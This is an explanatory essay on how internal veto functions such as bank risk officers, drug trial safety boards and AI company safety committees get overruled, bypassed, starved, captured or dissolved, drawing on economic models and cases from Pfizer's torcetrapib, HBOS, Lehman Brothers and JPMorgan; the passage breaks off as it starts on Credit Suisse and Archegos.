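# Why Internal Veto Functions Fail Under Commercial Pressure

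## What is an internal veto, and who holds one?

Many organisations give some staff the power to stop work that looks too dangerous, too badly made or illegal. A bank's risk officer can turn down a loan, a drug factory's quality unit can reject a batch, and at some AI companies a safety committee can hold back a new model. These people often see a problem earlier and in more detail than outsiders can, but they work for the organisation that loses money when they refuse.

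One such refusal came on 2 December 2006, when the drug maker Pfizer announced that it was stopping every clinical trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol pill. The safety board monitoring the main trial had recommended ending it that day. *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (Mail & Guardian, 2006) reported 82 deaths among patients who took torcetrapib with Pfizer's older drug Lipitor, compared with 51 among those who took Lipitor alone. Pfizer had designed torcetrapib to replace Lipitor when Lipitor's patent expired. Pfizer's shares fell 11%, a loss of $21 billion in market value, according to *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug* (The New York Sun).

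An internal veto function is a person, unit or committee inside an organisation whose refusal, on grounds of risk, quality or law, should stop an activity under the organisation's own rules. A trial safety board is only loosely "inside", because its members are outside scientists. But Pfizer had hired the board for its trial, as is customary in the industry, and the members reviewed the trial data every month, according to *Scrutiny of Other Heart Drugs Could Grow After Failed Trial* (2006). Commercial pressure is the harm to revenue, schedule, market position or funding that a refusal causes the organisation or its managers, and in Pfizer's case it was about as great as such harm gets.

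Managers are free to ignore advice, but to go ahead after a veto they must either break a rule or find a superior willing to reverse the refusal. Some arrangements fall in between. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common guidelines for banks in the European Union, proposes in its *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) that banks use a "strengthened" approval process for any decision on which the head of risk has expressed a negative view. Managers could still go ahead, but they would need more time and more approvals.

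Internal audit differs from a veto in its timing. Auditors check whether the controls worked, usually after the loan has gone out or the product has shipped, and they can report a failure but not prevent it. An outside regulator can prevent one, sometimes with more force than anyone in the company. But a company can cut its own staff's budget, move them to another department or rewrite their mandate, and it cannot do any of this to its regulator. In the torcetrapib case, the US Food and Drug Administration did not have to order the halt. It heard of the decision on the day and supported it, as DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006) reported.

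### The main holders

In a bank, the chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive responsible for measuring and limiting risk, and the compliance unit checks that the bank's business is lawful. Neither automatically has a veto. Under the EBA's draft, the head of risk must be able to challenge decisions, but the bank chooses whether to grant a right to veto them. A bank that grants one must specify its scope, how a veto can be appealed and the board's role, and the right covers only decisions made below the board. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, goes a little further. Its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) includes, among the good practices the ECB has observed, a CRO's veto over loans in the highest credit committee, material investments and changes to risk limits. The ECB (2026) has since stressed that its guidance does not bind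 banks, and it plans to replace the draft in early 2027 with a report on good practices alone.

A drug maker's quality unit has a firmer position because US manufacturing rules give it the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. A trial safety board, or data safety monitoring board, reviews a trial's results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue. During this time, the people running the trial do not know which patients are getting the drug.

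In aerospace, the comparable body is the technical authority, an engineering approval line, such as NASA's, that is separate from the managers responsible for a programme's cost and schedule. An AI company's safety committee reviews the evidence on a model's dangers before release. OpenAI, for example, announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a launch. Such a committee usually works from a frontier safety framework, the company's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

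### The three lines model

Companies commonly use a three-line scheme from banking and internal audit to explain where such people belong. In the ECB's version, the business units form the first line, which takes risks and is directly responsible for managing them. The second line consists of risk management and compliance. Risk staff identify, measure and report the same risks independently of the business, and compliance staff monitor whether the bank follows the law. Internal audit, the third line, reviews the work of the first two and informs the board of deficiencies. For example, a trader who wants to buy a risky bond is in the first line, the risk analyst who questions the purchase is in the second, and the auditor who later checks whether the bank considered the analyst's concerns is in the third.

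Most internal veto functions belong to the second line of the "three lines" model, yet the model gives the second line no right to refuse. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) issued the best-known version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and later dropped the reference to defence. It published the current text on 8 July 2026 among its *Statements of Position*. The governance commentator Norman Marks quotes the definitions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*. By his account, the 2020 version had second-line teams "oversee" the first line, set policies and monitor adherence, whereas the new one has them provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". A team can do all four without having the power to stop anything.

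Marks prefers the new wording because he regards risk management as a way of helping managers to decide well. But he complains that the definition is now so wide that it could cover finance staff, production supervisors and senior management itself, and he doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. The boundary with internal audit is also unclear. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* reports survey results in which roughly 32% of internal audit leaders had at least some second-line involvement, so some auditors may end up checking work they helped with. The model is useful for locating a veto holder on an organisation chart, but whether that person can stop anything depends on the company's own rules and on whether people follow them.

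### Formal and real authority

Economists commonly describe the gap between the rules and what people do using Aghion and Tirole's (1997) distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they attribute the difference between the two to information.

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects. There are several possible projects, which look identical until someone investigates. The principal's favourite would bring her a profit of *B*, and the agent has a favourite of his own. If the agent's favourite goes ahead, the principal can expect only a fraction α of *B*. The number α, somewhere above 0 and up to 1, measures how far the agent's choice also serves the principal. The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability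 *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Each pays more in effort for a better chance of knowing. The principal's expected payoff is then

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigation. The first term covers the cases in which she knows the facts and picks what she wants. The second covers the cases in which only the agent knows. She could reject his proposal, but she has nothing better to put in its place, and on average it does her some good, so she rubber-stamps it. The agent then has real authority without any formal authority.

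Suppose the written rules give a risk officer the final say on every new product, but the officer has time to understand only one proposal in ten (*E* = 0.1), while the sales desk understands nine in ten of its own (*e* = 0.9). The officer's judgement settles 10% of cases. In 81% the desk gets what it proposed, and in the remaining 9% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

Aghion and Tirole's model does not fit perfectly, because its principal chooses among projects, whereas a veto holder can only say no. Approving proposals unexamined also makes sense only while α is above zero. A risk officer who expected unexamined proposals to do harm on average should refuse them, and might well do so in a company where refusing had no bad consequences.

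Aghion and Tirole also explain how overload and urgency shift real control to the people making proposals. A superior with too many decisions cannot study each one. In their example of urgency, outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved are usually forced to accept it. A safety reviewer who first sees a product in the week of its launch is in much the same position. Formal authority can also reduce what its holder learns. When an agent's goals differ enough from the principal's, the agent may withhold information for fear of how the principal would use it, so a business unit may tell a risk officer less because the officer has a veto.

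A veto holder usually has a boss too, and is the agent in that relationship. A superior with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, and Aghion and Tirole expect her to hold back only if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart. This helps explain the torcetrapib case, in which the safety board had no formal veto and could only make recommendations to Pfizer. The board had seen the deaths in each group, which Pfizer's managers had not, and nobody at Pfizer wanted to sell a drug that killed patients. The board therefore had real authority, which many CROs with a written veto lack.

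### Five ways to lose a veto

*Overruling* means that a superior hears the refusal and proceeds anyway. For example, a chief risk officer might reject a property loan on Monday, and the chief executive might sign it on Tuesday. A single reversal does not necessarily mean the veto has failed, since any sensible veto can be appealed. The veto has failed if appeals succeed whenever enough money is involved.

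*Bypassing* means that managers make the decision without the veto holder, or redefine it so that it needs no approval. For example, an AI company might require a safety review for every "launch", and a product team might avoid the review by calling its release a "preview". To prevent this, the EBA's draft requires banks to define in writing what counts as a new product or a significant change, and to give the risk function the power to send changes to existing products through the formal approval process.

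*Starving* leaves a function with all its powers but without the staff, money, time or data to use them. For example, two inspectors might have until Friday to clear forty batches, with no access to the laboratory's database. The risk officer in the example above has the same problem, but here someone has set the budget that keeps *E* low. Under the EBA's draft, a bank should not start a new activity until it has adequate resources to understand and manage the risks.

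*Capture* means that the veto holder comes to judge as the business side does because of pay, career, loyalty or shared beliefs. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch date might sincerely conclude that the remaining risks are small. Pay is the easiest of these to regulate, and the EBA's draft would bar banks from linking control staff's pay to the performance of the activities they monitor.

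The last is *dissolving*, in which the company disbands the function, merges it into the units it checks or rewrites its rules. For example, a company might make its quality unit a team within production that reports to the plant manager. EU law limits this at banks, which must maintain risk, compliance and audit functions and may not remove the head of one without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. A company that set up its safety committee voluntarily may face no such limits.

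The five kinds of failure often occur together, but they leave different traces. Overruling leaves a record of an objection followed by a contrary decision, which an inquiry can find years later. Bypassing leaves nothing in the veto holder's files, while capture leaves a signed approval.

### How to tell whether a veto is real

The most direct evidence of an internal veto is a costly refusal that held. Pfizer's decision to stop developing torcetrapib was costly, and it came at an awkward time, two days after a meeting with analysts that PharmaTimes' *Pfizer faces share price collapse as torcetrapib is terminated* (2006) described as upbeat. But the case is less informative than it looks, because deaths were 60% higher on the drug and Pfizer would have found it very hard to defend carrying on. A refusal over an ambiguous test result, with a competitor about to launch, would be a harder test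 of a veto, but newspapers seldom report such refusals.

So one needs internal records. The ECB lists it as good practice for banks to document each use of the CRO's veto, with its grounds, and to report the cases regularly to the board or its risk committee. Besides the number of refusals, a useful file would show what each one cost, how many a superior reversed and why, and how many comparable decisions never reached the veto holder. Even a high count can mislead, since a unit that blocks dozens of trivial requests may still approve the one product that matters.

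A count of zero vetoes is even harder to interpret. The veto holder may be powerless and know it, or the veto may work so well that nobody submits a proposal they expect to be vetoed. Similarly, a president who never vetoes a bill may be weak, or may face a legislature that changes its bills in advance to avoid a veto.

At two imaginary banks, the CRO approved all 200 large loans submitted for approval last year. At one, lending staff had dropped 15 other loans and demanded more collateral on 30 after talking to the CRO. At the other, all 200 went through as first drafted. The banks' approval statistics are identical, and only the drafts, withdrawn proposals and early emails would show the difference. Changes over time can also help distinguish them. If a veto had been deterring bad proposals, riskier ones should start to appear once the CRO leaves or the rules loosen, whereas losing a powerless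 CRO should change nothing.

This kind of evidence is least useful for detecting capture. If the lending staff and the CRO agree on everything, the staff may have learned caution from the CRO, or the CRO may have adopted their optimism. The drafts would look equally clean in both cases, and the difference might show only in how the loans turn out.

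## Why would a company weaken a check that it set up itself?

A company that gives someone a veto presumably expects some refusals to be worth their cost. But a manager usually decides whether to respect or reverse a particular refusal, and the manager's gains and losses differ from the company's.

Suppose a safety reviewer refuses to approve a product that has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. Fixing the fault would delay the launch and cost the company $10 million. An accident would cost it $2 billion, so launching now carries an expected loss of $20 million, and the company should wait. But the manager in charge would lose a $200,000 bonus by waiting. If the manager launches and an accident follows, dismissal and a ruined reputation would cost the manager $5 million, which at a 1% chance is an expected loss of $50,000. The manager therefore has an expected gain of $150,000 from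 overruling the reviewer, even though doing so increases the company's expected loss by $10 million.

The manager would respect the refusal if the risk were high enough. The company should wait whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.5% ($10 million divided by $2 billion), but the manager gains by waiting only above 4% ($200,000 divided by $5 million). At any risk between the two, the manager launches a product that the company should hold back. The thresholds differ because the manager bears 2% of the cost of a delay but only 0.25% of the cost of an accident. Nobody can personally lose $2 billion, so the easier way to close the gap is to shrink the launch-date bonus, here to $25,000. If the accident would happen years later, and the manager has an even chance of leaving unscathed before then, the manager's threshold rises from 4% to 8%.

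Shareholders can be in the same position as the manager. If their company is worth $500 million, they cannot lose $2 billion, because the company would go bankrupt first and leave victims and creditors with the rest of the loss. Their expected loss from launching is only $5 million, less than the cost of the delay. They would want the refusal reversed, and the veto would protect only people outside the company.

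### What a run of safe outcomes proves

If managers overrule the reviewer on fifty of these launches, each with a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. So roughly three times in five, the company has no disasters, saves $500 million by avoiding delays, and has a reviewer who appears to have been wrong fifty times. The launches were still a bad bet, because the expected cost of disasters was $1 billion.

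A short run of safe launches should lower a director's estimate of the risk only modestly. Suppose a director thinks it equally likely that launches of a certain kind carry a 5% risk or none at all. Ten launches then go well. The chance of ten safe outcomes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the risk is 5%, and 100% if there is no risk. By Bayes' rule, the director's belief in the 5% risk should fall from 50% to 0.60/(0.60 + 1), or about 37%. The director's estimate of the next launch's risk should then be almost 1.9%, still well above the 0.5% at which the company should wait. It would take 43 safe launches in a row to bring the estimate below 0.5%.

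When a refusal stands, nobody learns whether the product would have failed. The company sees a result only when it overrules a refusal, and most of those launches are safe, so the reviewer looks too cautious. Even ten safe launches do not prove that the reviewer was wrong, but managers may then give the next warning less weight, which is part of what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance.

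### When competitors skip their checks

A firm may also drop its checks when its managers and shareholders want exactly the same thing. Bouvard and Lee derive this result in *Risk Management Failures* (2019) from a model in which financial firms compete for a limited number of profitable trades. Each trade is worth π to any firm, plus a private value that depends on how well the trade fits the risks the firm already holds. With probability ρ, the fit is good and adds α₊. Otherwise, the fit is bad enough to make the trade a loss.

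Before searching for trades, each firm decides whether to switch on its risk management, which investigates every trade for a fixed time and blocks the bad ones. If rivals will have taken all the trades by time *T*, a firm's expected profit is

*p*<sub>d</sub>(*T*)·ρ(π + α₊) with checks, or *p*<sub>h</sub>(*T*)·π without them

where *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance of finding a trade and finishing the investigation in time, and *p*<sub>h</sub> is the chance of finding one in time. Checks raise the profit per trade but reduce the chance of getting one, so a firm does better without them when *T* is short. And *T* depends on the other firms. Those that skip their checks trade sooner and accept bad trades as well as good ones, so they use up the opportunities faster and leave everyone else less time.

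For example, suppose that four trades in five earn $2 million and the fifth loses $3 million, so an unchecked trade earns $1 million on average. Finding a trade takes a day on average, checking it takes another day, and there are enough trades for half the firms. In a boom, every trade is worth an extra $500,000. Bouvard and Lee's formulas then give a single firm these expected profits:

| Market | What the other firms do | Profit with checks | Profit without checks |
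|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Check | $1.00 million | $0.86 million |
| Ordinary | Skip checks | $0 | $0.50 million |
| Boom | Check | $1.25 million | $1.29 million |
| Boom | Skip checks | $0 | $0.75 million |

In the ordinary market, each firm does best by doing what the others do. No firm gains by dropping its check while the others keep theirs, but if none of them check, the trades run out in about 17 hours, before a single check could finish, and a firm that checks earns nothing. In the boom, a firm earns more by skipping the check even when all the others check, so all the firms stop checking. Each then earns $0.75 million, less than the $1 million it earned with checks before the boom.

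Bouvard and Lee expect the worst failures where checking is slow, opportunities are short-lived, and a booming market offers trades with a small chance of catastrophic loss. As evidence of the time pressure, they cite a report that most major US banks estimated their risks with a quick method because a more precise one took too long. The race to the bottom is a theoretical result that depends on rivals being able to take the whole opportunity. A company whose customers would wait a month for a safer product is under much less pressure. How closely competition between AI companies resembles the model is a separate question.

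If the model applies, a chief executive who cuts the time for risk reviews may be serving the shareholders well, and paying managers differently would not help. A single firm also cannot solve the problem by being careful on its own. Bouvard and Lee therefore favour mandatory standards for the quality of risk management. They argue that requiring banks to hold more capital, the usual tool of bank regulation, does not address the cause.

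### When independence stops working

A common remedy for split incentives is to make the checker independent, with a salary that does not depend on the business. *Financial Risk Management*, by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, models when this fails. A trader chooses between a riskier and a safer asset with the same average value, and a risk manager approves or rejects the choice. Both see a signal of which asset will pay off, and the signal is right with probability θ > 1/2. The trader receives a bonus if her asset pays off and loses nothing if it fails, so she leans towards the riskier one. The risk manager also receives some reward for a success, but he must weigh it against the cost of the capital the trade would tie up.

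The risk manager's veto works mainly by deterring her. When the signal favours the safer asset, she chooses it if

θ·*F*(θ·*h*₂)·*g*₂ > (1 − θ)·*F*((1 − θ)·*h*₁)·*g*₁

*g*₁ and *g*₂ are her bonuses for a success with the riskier and the safer asset, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the risk manager's rewards. *F* gives the probability that the cost of capital is low enough for him to approve. Each side of the inequality is the chance that the asset pays off, times the chance of approval, times the bonus.

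Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time, the risk manager's reward is 1 for either asset, and the cost of capital is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He then approves the safer asset 70% of the time and the riskier one 30% of the time. The trader follows the signal unless the riskier asset's bonus is more than 5.4 times the safer one's. Without a risk manager, that threshold would be 2.3 times. If the bank doubles the risk manager's own reward for a successful risky trade, the threshold falls to 2.7 times, so he still has his veto but it has lost most of its effect on what she proposes.

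Larger bonuses for big wins weaken the check in the same way, and so can riskier assets. If the riskier asset becomes riskier still, with the same average payoff, its best outcome grows, and so does the trader's bonus for it. She may then start ignoring the risk manager, even though his pay is flat. A bank could therefore weaken its risk department just by moving into riskier products. Landier and colleagues suggest raising the capital charge on a trade when the evidence is against it, which gives the risk manager a stronger reason to refuse. But they note that such a charge does little if it follows market prices while the market is underpricing risk.

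Some statistical evidence suggests that independent subordinates matter. In *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues call a top executive independent if the executive joined the firm before the chief executive was appointed. Firms with a smaller share of these executives were less profitable and earned lower shareholder returns after large acquisitions, even after controlling for board independence. Independent executives may talk their chief executive out of bad deals. Or senior people may leave badly run firms sooner, which would produce the same pattern.

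### Favours between the checker and the checked

An independent checker can still make a deal with the people being checked. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, models this as a hierarchy of an employer, a supervisor and a worker. In his example, the supervisor is a production engineer who inspects a sample of the worker's pieces for faults, while the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the employer can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary is enough to make the engineer honest, because lying brings no gain.

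Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The two do best by reporting few faults and sharing the benefit. In this example, the employer cannot get the truth however much she pays, so she would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is this extreme because she never observes quality. If she could later see something related to quality, such as the number of customer complaints, she could tie the engineer's pay to it and recover some of the information.

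Tirole expects most of these hidden rewards to take forms other than money. The manager in the launch example gains $150,000 by going ahead, which is reason enough to do quite a lot for a reviewer on a fixed salary, such as supporting a promotion or finding the reviewer a better job. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar include a similar deal in their own model, where traders offer risk managers careers in the trading business. Such deals are more likely to defeat the check when there is a wider gap between what the trader and the risk manager stand to gain from the risky asset. This complicates the design of a risk manager's pay, because a flat salary makes him more independent but also means a smaller reward can win him over.

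A supervisor can collude with a worker without lying. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the worker rewards the supervisor for not looking. For example, an inspector can run fewer tests, which leaves no false report for anyone to find.

As evidence, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting office and the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen mostly sided with their employees, and managers found it hard to get information from them. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce understandings like these, which may be one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. But a reviewer who is new to a post knows less about the product and so has less real authority.

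### Checks that exist to satisfy outsiders

The economic models assume that somebody at the top wants the check to work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, drop this assumption. They argue that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and programmes because outsiders regard them as proper. For example, organisations added safety and environmental programmes as safety and pollution became public issues and professions grew up around them. These programmes bring legitimacy, which helps organisations get money and survive, whether or not the programmes make anything safer.

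Following every such programme to the letter would get in the way of the work. Organisations usually solve this by what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure but letting daily work follow practical needs. They state their goals vaguely, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony. Outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies often go along with this because they also find it easier to accept credentials than to investigate.

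A decoupled safety committee might have a charter, expert members and monthly meetings, while nobody records whether its advice ever changed a launch. Its members could still be sincere. Meyer and Rowan do not regard decoupling as fraud. They think people acting in good faith may informally make up for much of what the structure fails to do, and they take no position on whether the overall effect is good or bad.

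The law can make a decoupled check more attractive. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, summarizing the sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 research, explains that the US Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. Edelman argues in *Working Law* (2016) that managers often responded with largely symbolic policies and procedures. Courts then came to treat anti-discrimination policies and diversity training as signs of fair practice without examining whether they worked, so the employers' own idea of compliance in effect became part of the law.

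This can also happen outside discrimination law. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* reports that US environmental, securities and health care law, among others, reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures, although there is little evidence that such structures prevent misconduct. A compliance department can therefore pay for itself by lowering liability, even if it never prevents any misconduct.

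It is uncertain how much of this applies to safety vetoes. Edelman's evidence comes from employment, where inequality has many causes and could persist even if the policies did some good. It is also hard to tell a decoupled check from one that managers overrule for their bonuses, because in both cases the reviewer objects and the product ships. The difference might appear when public attention increases. A company with a decoupled check would probably publish longer policies and appoint more experts but keep launching products as before. If bonuses were the cause, changing them should affect the company's launch decisions.

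### When the checker is wrong

Reviewers have skewed incentives too. People blame them for accidents they allowed, but hardly ever for benefits lost when they refuse. For example, patients who would have been helped by a delayed drug rarely know who delayed it. *Risk Management the Revealing Hand* (2016) reports a belief that giving risk managers more power and influence will inhibit innovation and entrepreneurship. That belief is an opinion, not a measurement, but the launch example could easily include the incentive behind it.

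Suppose a reviewer would lose $300,000 in future earnings if an approved product caused an accident, and would lose nothing by refusing. The reviewer would gain by refusing at any risk above zero. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, the company's expected loss from launching is $2 million, far less than the $10 million cost of waiting, and the manager is right to overrule the reviewer. Now suppose each refusal costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1,500 in strained relations with colleagues. The reviewer would refuse only at risks above 0.5%, which is the threshold the company would want. A little pressure on reviewers can therefore be useful, but the managers who apply it have no reason to stop at $1,500.

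Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's model has the same implication. Their risk manager approves a trade only if his expected reward from its success exceeds the cost of capital, so he would approve nothing if he had no stake in success.

In the launch example, overruling is right when the risk is below 0.5% and wrong when it is between 0.5% and 4%. Above 4%, the manager would not want to launch anyway. These thresholds include only the company's own losses. If an accident would also do $2 billion of harm to outsiders that the company never pays for, the right threshold for society is 0.25%, so overruling at a risk between 0.25% and 0.5% is good for the company but bad for society.

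In *Risk Management Failures*, Stulz (2022) distinguishes flawed assessments of risk from decisions that lost money but were reasonable when the company made them. Likewise, overruling a reviewer may have been a mistake even if it ended well. Judging a case fairly requires the estimates and reasons that the reviewer and the manager wrote down beforehand. It also matters whether the manager answered the objection, for instance by running a new test or pointing out an error in the reviewer's analysis, or only repeated the launch date.

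The cost of delay is a legitimate reason to overrule the check. If waiting cost the company $30 million instead of $10 million, launching at a 1% risk would be the better choice. A well-run company should therefore overrule the check more often when delays are expensive. It should not do so more often in the last weeks of a bonus year, and that pattern would be good evidence that managers were acting for themselves.

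Outcomes can settle some disputes, given enough cases. Suppose the reviewer put the risk of each launch at 5% and the manager put it at 1%. Fifty safe launches would be about eight times as likely if the manager was right, so the reviewer should probably reconsider. But if the two estimates were 1% and 0.1%, fifty safe launches would be only 1.6 times as likely if the manager was right. For rare disasters, a company would have to rely much more on near misses and on the quality of each side's arguments at the time.

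## How did banks' risk and compliance officers lose their say?

When a large bank fails or loses billions, a government, a court or the bank's own board usually appoints investigators. They can read emails, minutes and daily limit reports that outsiders never see, so banking has an unusually full record of internal checks that failed. Six cases from the past two decades differ considerably in who might have refused and what stopped them.

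### HBOS and its head of regulatory risk

Halifax, a mortgage lender, and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. The merged bank failed in October 2008, and taxpayers put in £20.5 billion, according to International Business Times UK. In 2004, Paul Moore was its head of group regulatory risk. He oversaw managers' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and reported to the finance director, Mike Ellis.

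Moore gave his side in a 2009 memorandum to Parliament, which *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reproduces. His department had reviewed HBOS's sales culture and concluded that it was out of control. He told the board to consider carefully how much sales growth the retail bank could achieve without putting customers and staff at risk. The company secretary left this out of the minutes, and Ellis told Moore that minutes were not a verbatim record. Later the full version of a critical report was missing from the audit committee's papers, so Moore circulated it himself. The committee's chairman thanked him, but Ellis reprimanded him. Ellis also reprimanded him for suggesting that someone in his job should have a direct line to a non-executive director.

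James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, dismissed Moore in late 2004 and wrote that the decision was "mine and mine alone". In January 2005 the bank gave the new post of group risk director to Jo Dawson, whose background was in sales. Moore sued under the whistleblowing law, and HBOS settled in mid-2005 for substantial damages and a gagging order, which Moore broke when he wrote to Parliament.

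Crosby told a parliamentary commission that Moore's job had become redundant. The Herald reported Moore's reply that this was impossible because the regulator required banks to have someone in the role. The accountancy firm KPMG had reviewed the dismissal for the FSA in April 2005, according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*. Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job* reports KPMG's finding that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". But KPMG was also HBOS's auditor, a conflict of interest that Moore complained about to the Sunday Herald, and he says the firm never interviewed key witnesses. Crosby resigned as the FSA's deputy chairman in 2009, after Moore's memorandum became public, but his resignation does not establish why he dismissed Moore five years earlier.

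Evidence independent of Moore also indicates that HBOS's risk function was weak. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the FSA's successors, the FCA and PRA, found that the bank's three most senior and qualified risk staff had all left by the end of 2005. Three people without a background in risk then served as group risk director in three years. Colleagues thought highly of all three, and Dawson, one of the three, believed she had a strong technical team. But she also told the commission that group risk "was not an authority, it was an influence", and that it could not veto any decision.

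Each HBOS division had its own risk staff, who reported to the head of the division and whose pay depended on its performance. The regulators concluded that these staff had become too close to their divisions' targets. The central risk team had never had formal authority, and from 2006 it spent much of its time getting the bank's risk models approved under new international capital rules, because approval promised a competitive advantage. HBOS's risk staff were therefore captured in the divisions and starved of time for oversight at the centre.

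The warnings Moore documented were mostly about selling in the retail bank, although people often describe him as the man who predicted the collapse. The UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management"* (2013) reported the parliamentary commission's finding that losses in the corporate, international and treasury divisions would have made HBOS insolvent whatever happened to its funding. A later risk director said his team had always challenged the retail bank more effectively than the corporate division. When the team found weak controls in the Australian business, it could not get managers there to fix them. Moore's case is therefore good evidence of how HBOS treated objections, but it is not good evidence that listening to him would have saved the bank.

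The FSA might have made up for some of this. In December 2004, the month Moore left, it found that HBOS's group risk function still lacked influence over the business, according to Compliance Monitor. Yet in April 2008, six months before HBOS failed, FSA supervisors rated the risk from the bank's control functions "medium low", meaning they saw no need for further action.

### Limits that moved at Lehman Brothers and JPMorgan

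HBOS's central risk team could argue with a business but had no power to stop it. Other banks have tried to avoid the argument by agreeing on risk limits in advance. Once the measured risk reaches the limit, traders must stop buying or start selling. But managers can get back under a limit without selling if they raise it, change how they measure the risk, or leave some of the risk out of the calculation.

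The investment bank Lehman Brothers measured its "risk appetite" every day, meaning the amount it could expect to lose from market moves, defaults and sudden events while still earning a minimal profit. Lehman had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint on its risk-taking", as Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2010). The commission's rules also required an independent risk function that reported to senior management, but in 2006 and 2007 Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line.

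Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, found that Lehman raised its risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion, and exceeded it anyway. According to International Business Times' *As crisis grew, Lehman exceeded own risk limits*, this was part of a plan to "double down" on mortgages and property as other firms pulled back, in the hope of profiting when prices recovered. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, resisted a higher risk appetite in 2007. Lehman replaced her that year with its chief financial officer, who had no risk management experience, according to Financial Training Partners, a training company. Until June 2008, Lehman also left some of its largest risks out of its risk calculations.

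Of the six cases, Antoncic's is the nearest to plain overruling, though leaving out the largest risks was a form of bypassing. The limits were only one of several causes of Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008, the largest in history. Valukas thought the executives' decisions on risk were within the range of business judgement and so did not give creditors grounds to sue them. Lehman's management had set the limit and could change it without the agreement of anyone outside the bank.

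JPMorgan Chase had a better reputation for risk management than Lehman, but in 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The JPMorgan trader behind the losses held positions so large that traders at other firms called him the "London Whale". He worked for the chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. That office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of the year, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*.

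US Senate investigators, quoted by Common Dreams (2013), found that managers, risk staff and traders at the bank all received routine reports of breached risk limits, but that the reports led to no thorough review and no order to cut the positions. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* reports that by February the traders had reached about 270% of the amount permitted under one group of limits. Ina Drew, who ran the traders' office, agreed to an increase, writing "I have no memory of this limit" and calling it outdated. By mid-April one of the limits had been in breach for 71 days, and the excess was 1,074%.

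The bank also changed how it measured risk. Value at risk is an estimate of the most that a portfolio is likely to lose in a day, leaving aside the worst few days in a hundred. In January 2012 the chief investment office adopted a new model that cut its estimate by half overnight. A change like this would take a trading desk from 120% of its limit to 60% with the same positions, leaving it room to add more. When a different model indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, close to what the bank went on to lose, one of the office's own risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage".

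The new model's timing is suspicious because the office introduced it while it was over its limits. A lower estimate alone doesn't prove manipulation, since old models can exaggerate risk and banks often revise them. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May. The bank admitted to mistakes but maintained that its senior managers had acted in good faith. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) treats the change as part of a wider pattern in which staff tried to make models produce lower figures. Treasury & Risk (2013) quotes the report's conclusion that limit breaches "were routinely disregarded".

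This was mainly bypassing, because the new model redefined the trades so that they no longer needed an exception. The risk manager's reaction to the $6.3 billion estimate also suggests capture. An independent officer should have wanted to know how the model produced that figure, even if they doubted it.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's risk limits did not change, but nobody acted on them. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, bet on shares through swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the bank pays the client if the shares rise, and the client pays the bank if they fall. The bank usually buys the shares to cover itself and holds some of the client's money as collateral. If prices collapse and the client cannot pay, the bank loses whatever the collateral does not cover. Archegos defaulted in March 2021, and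 Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion.

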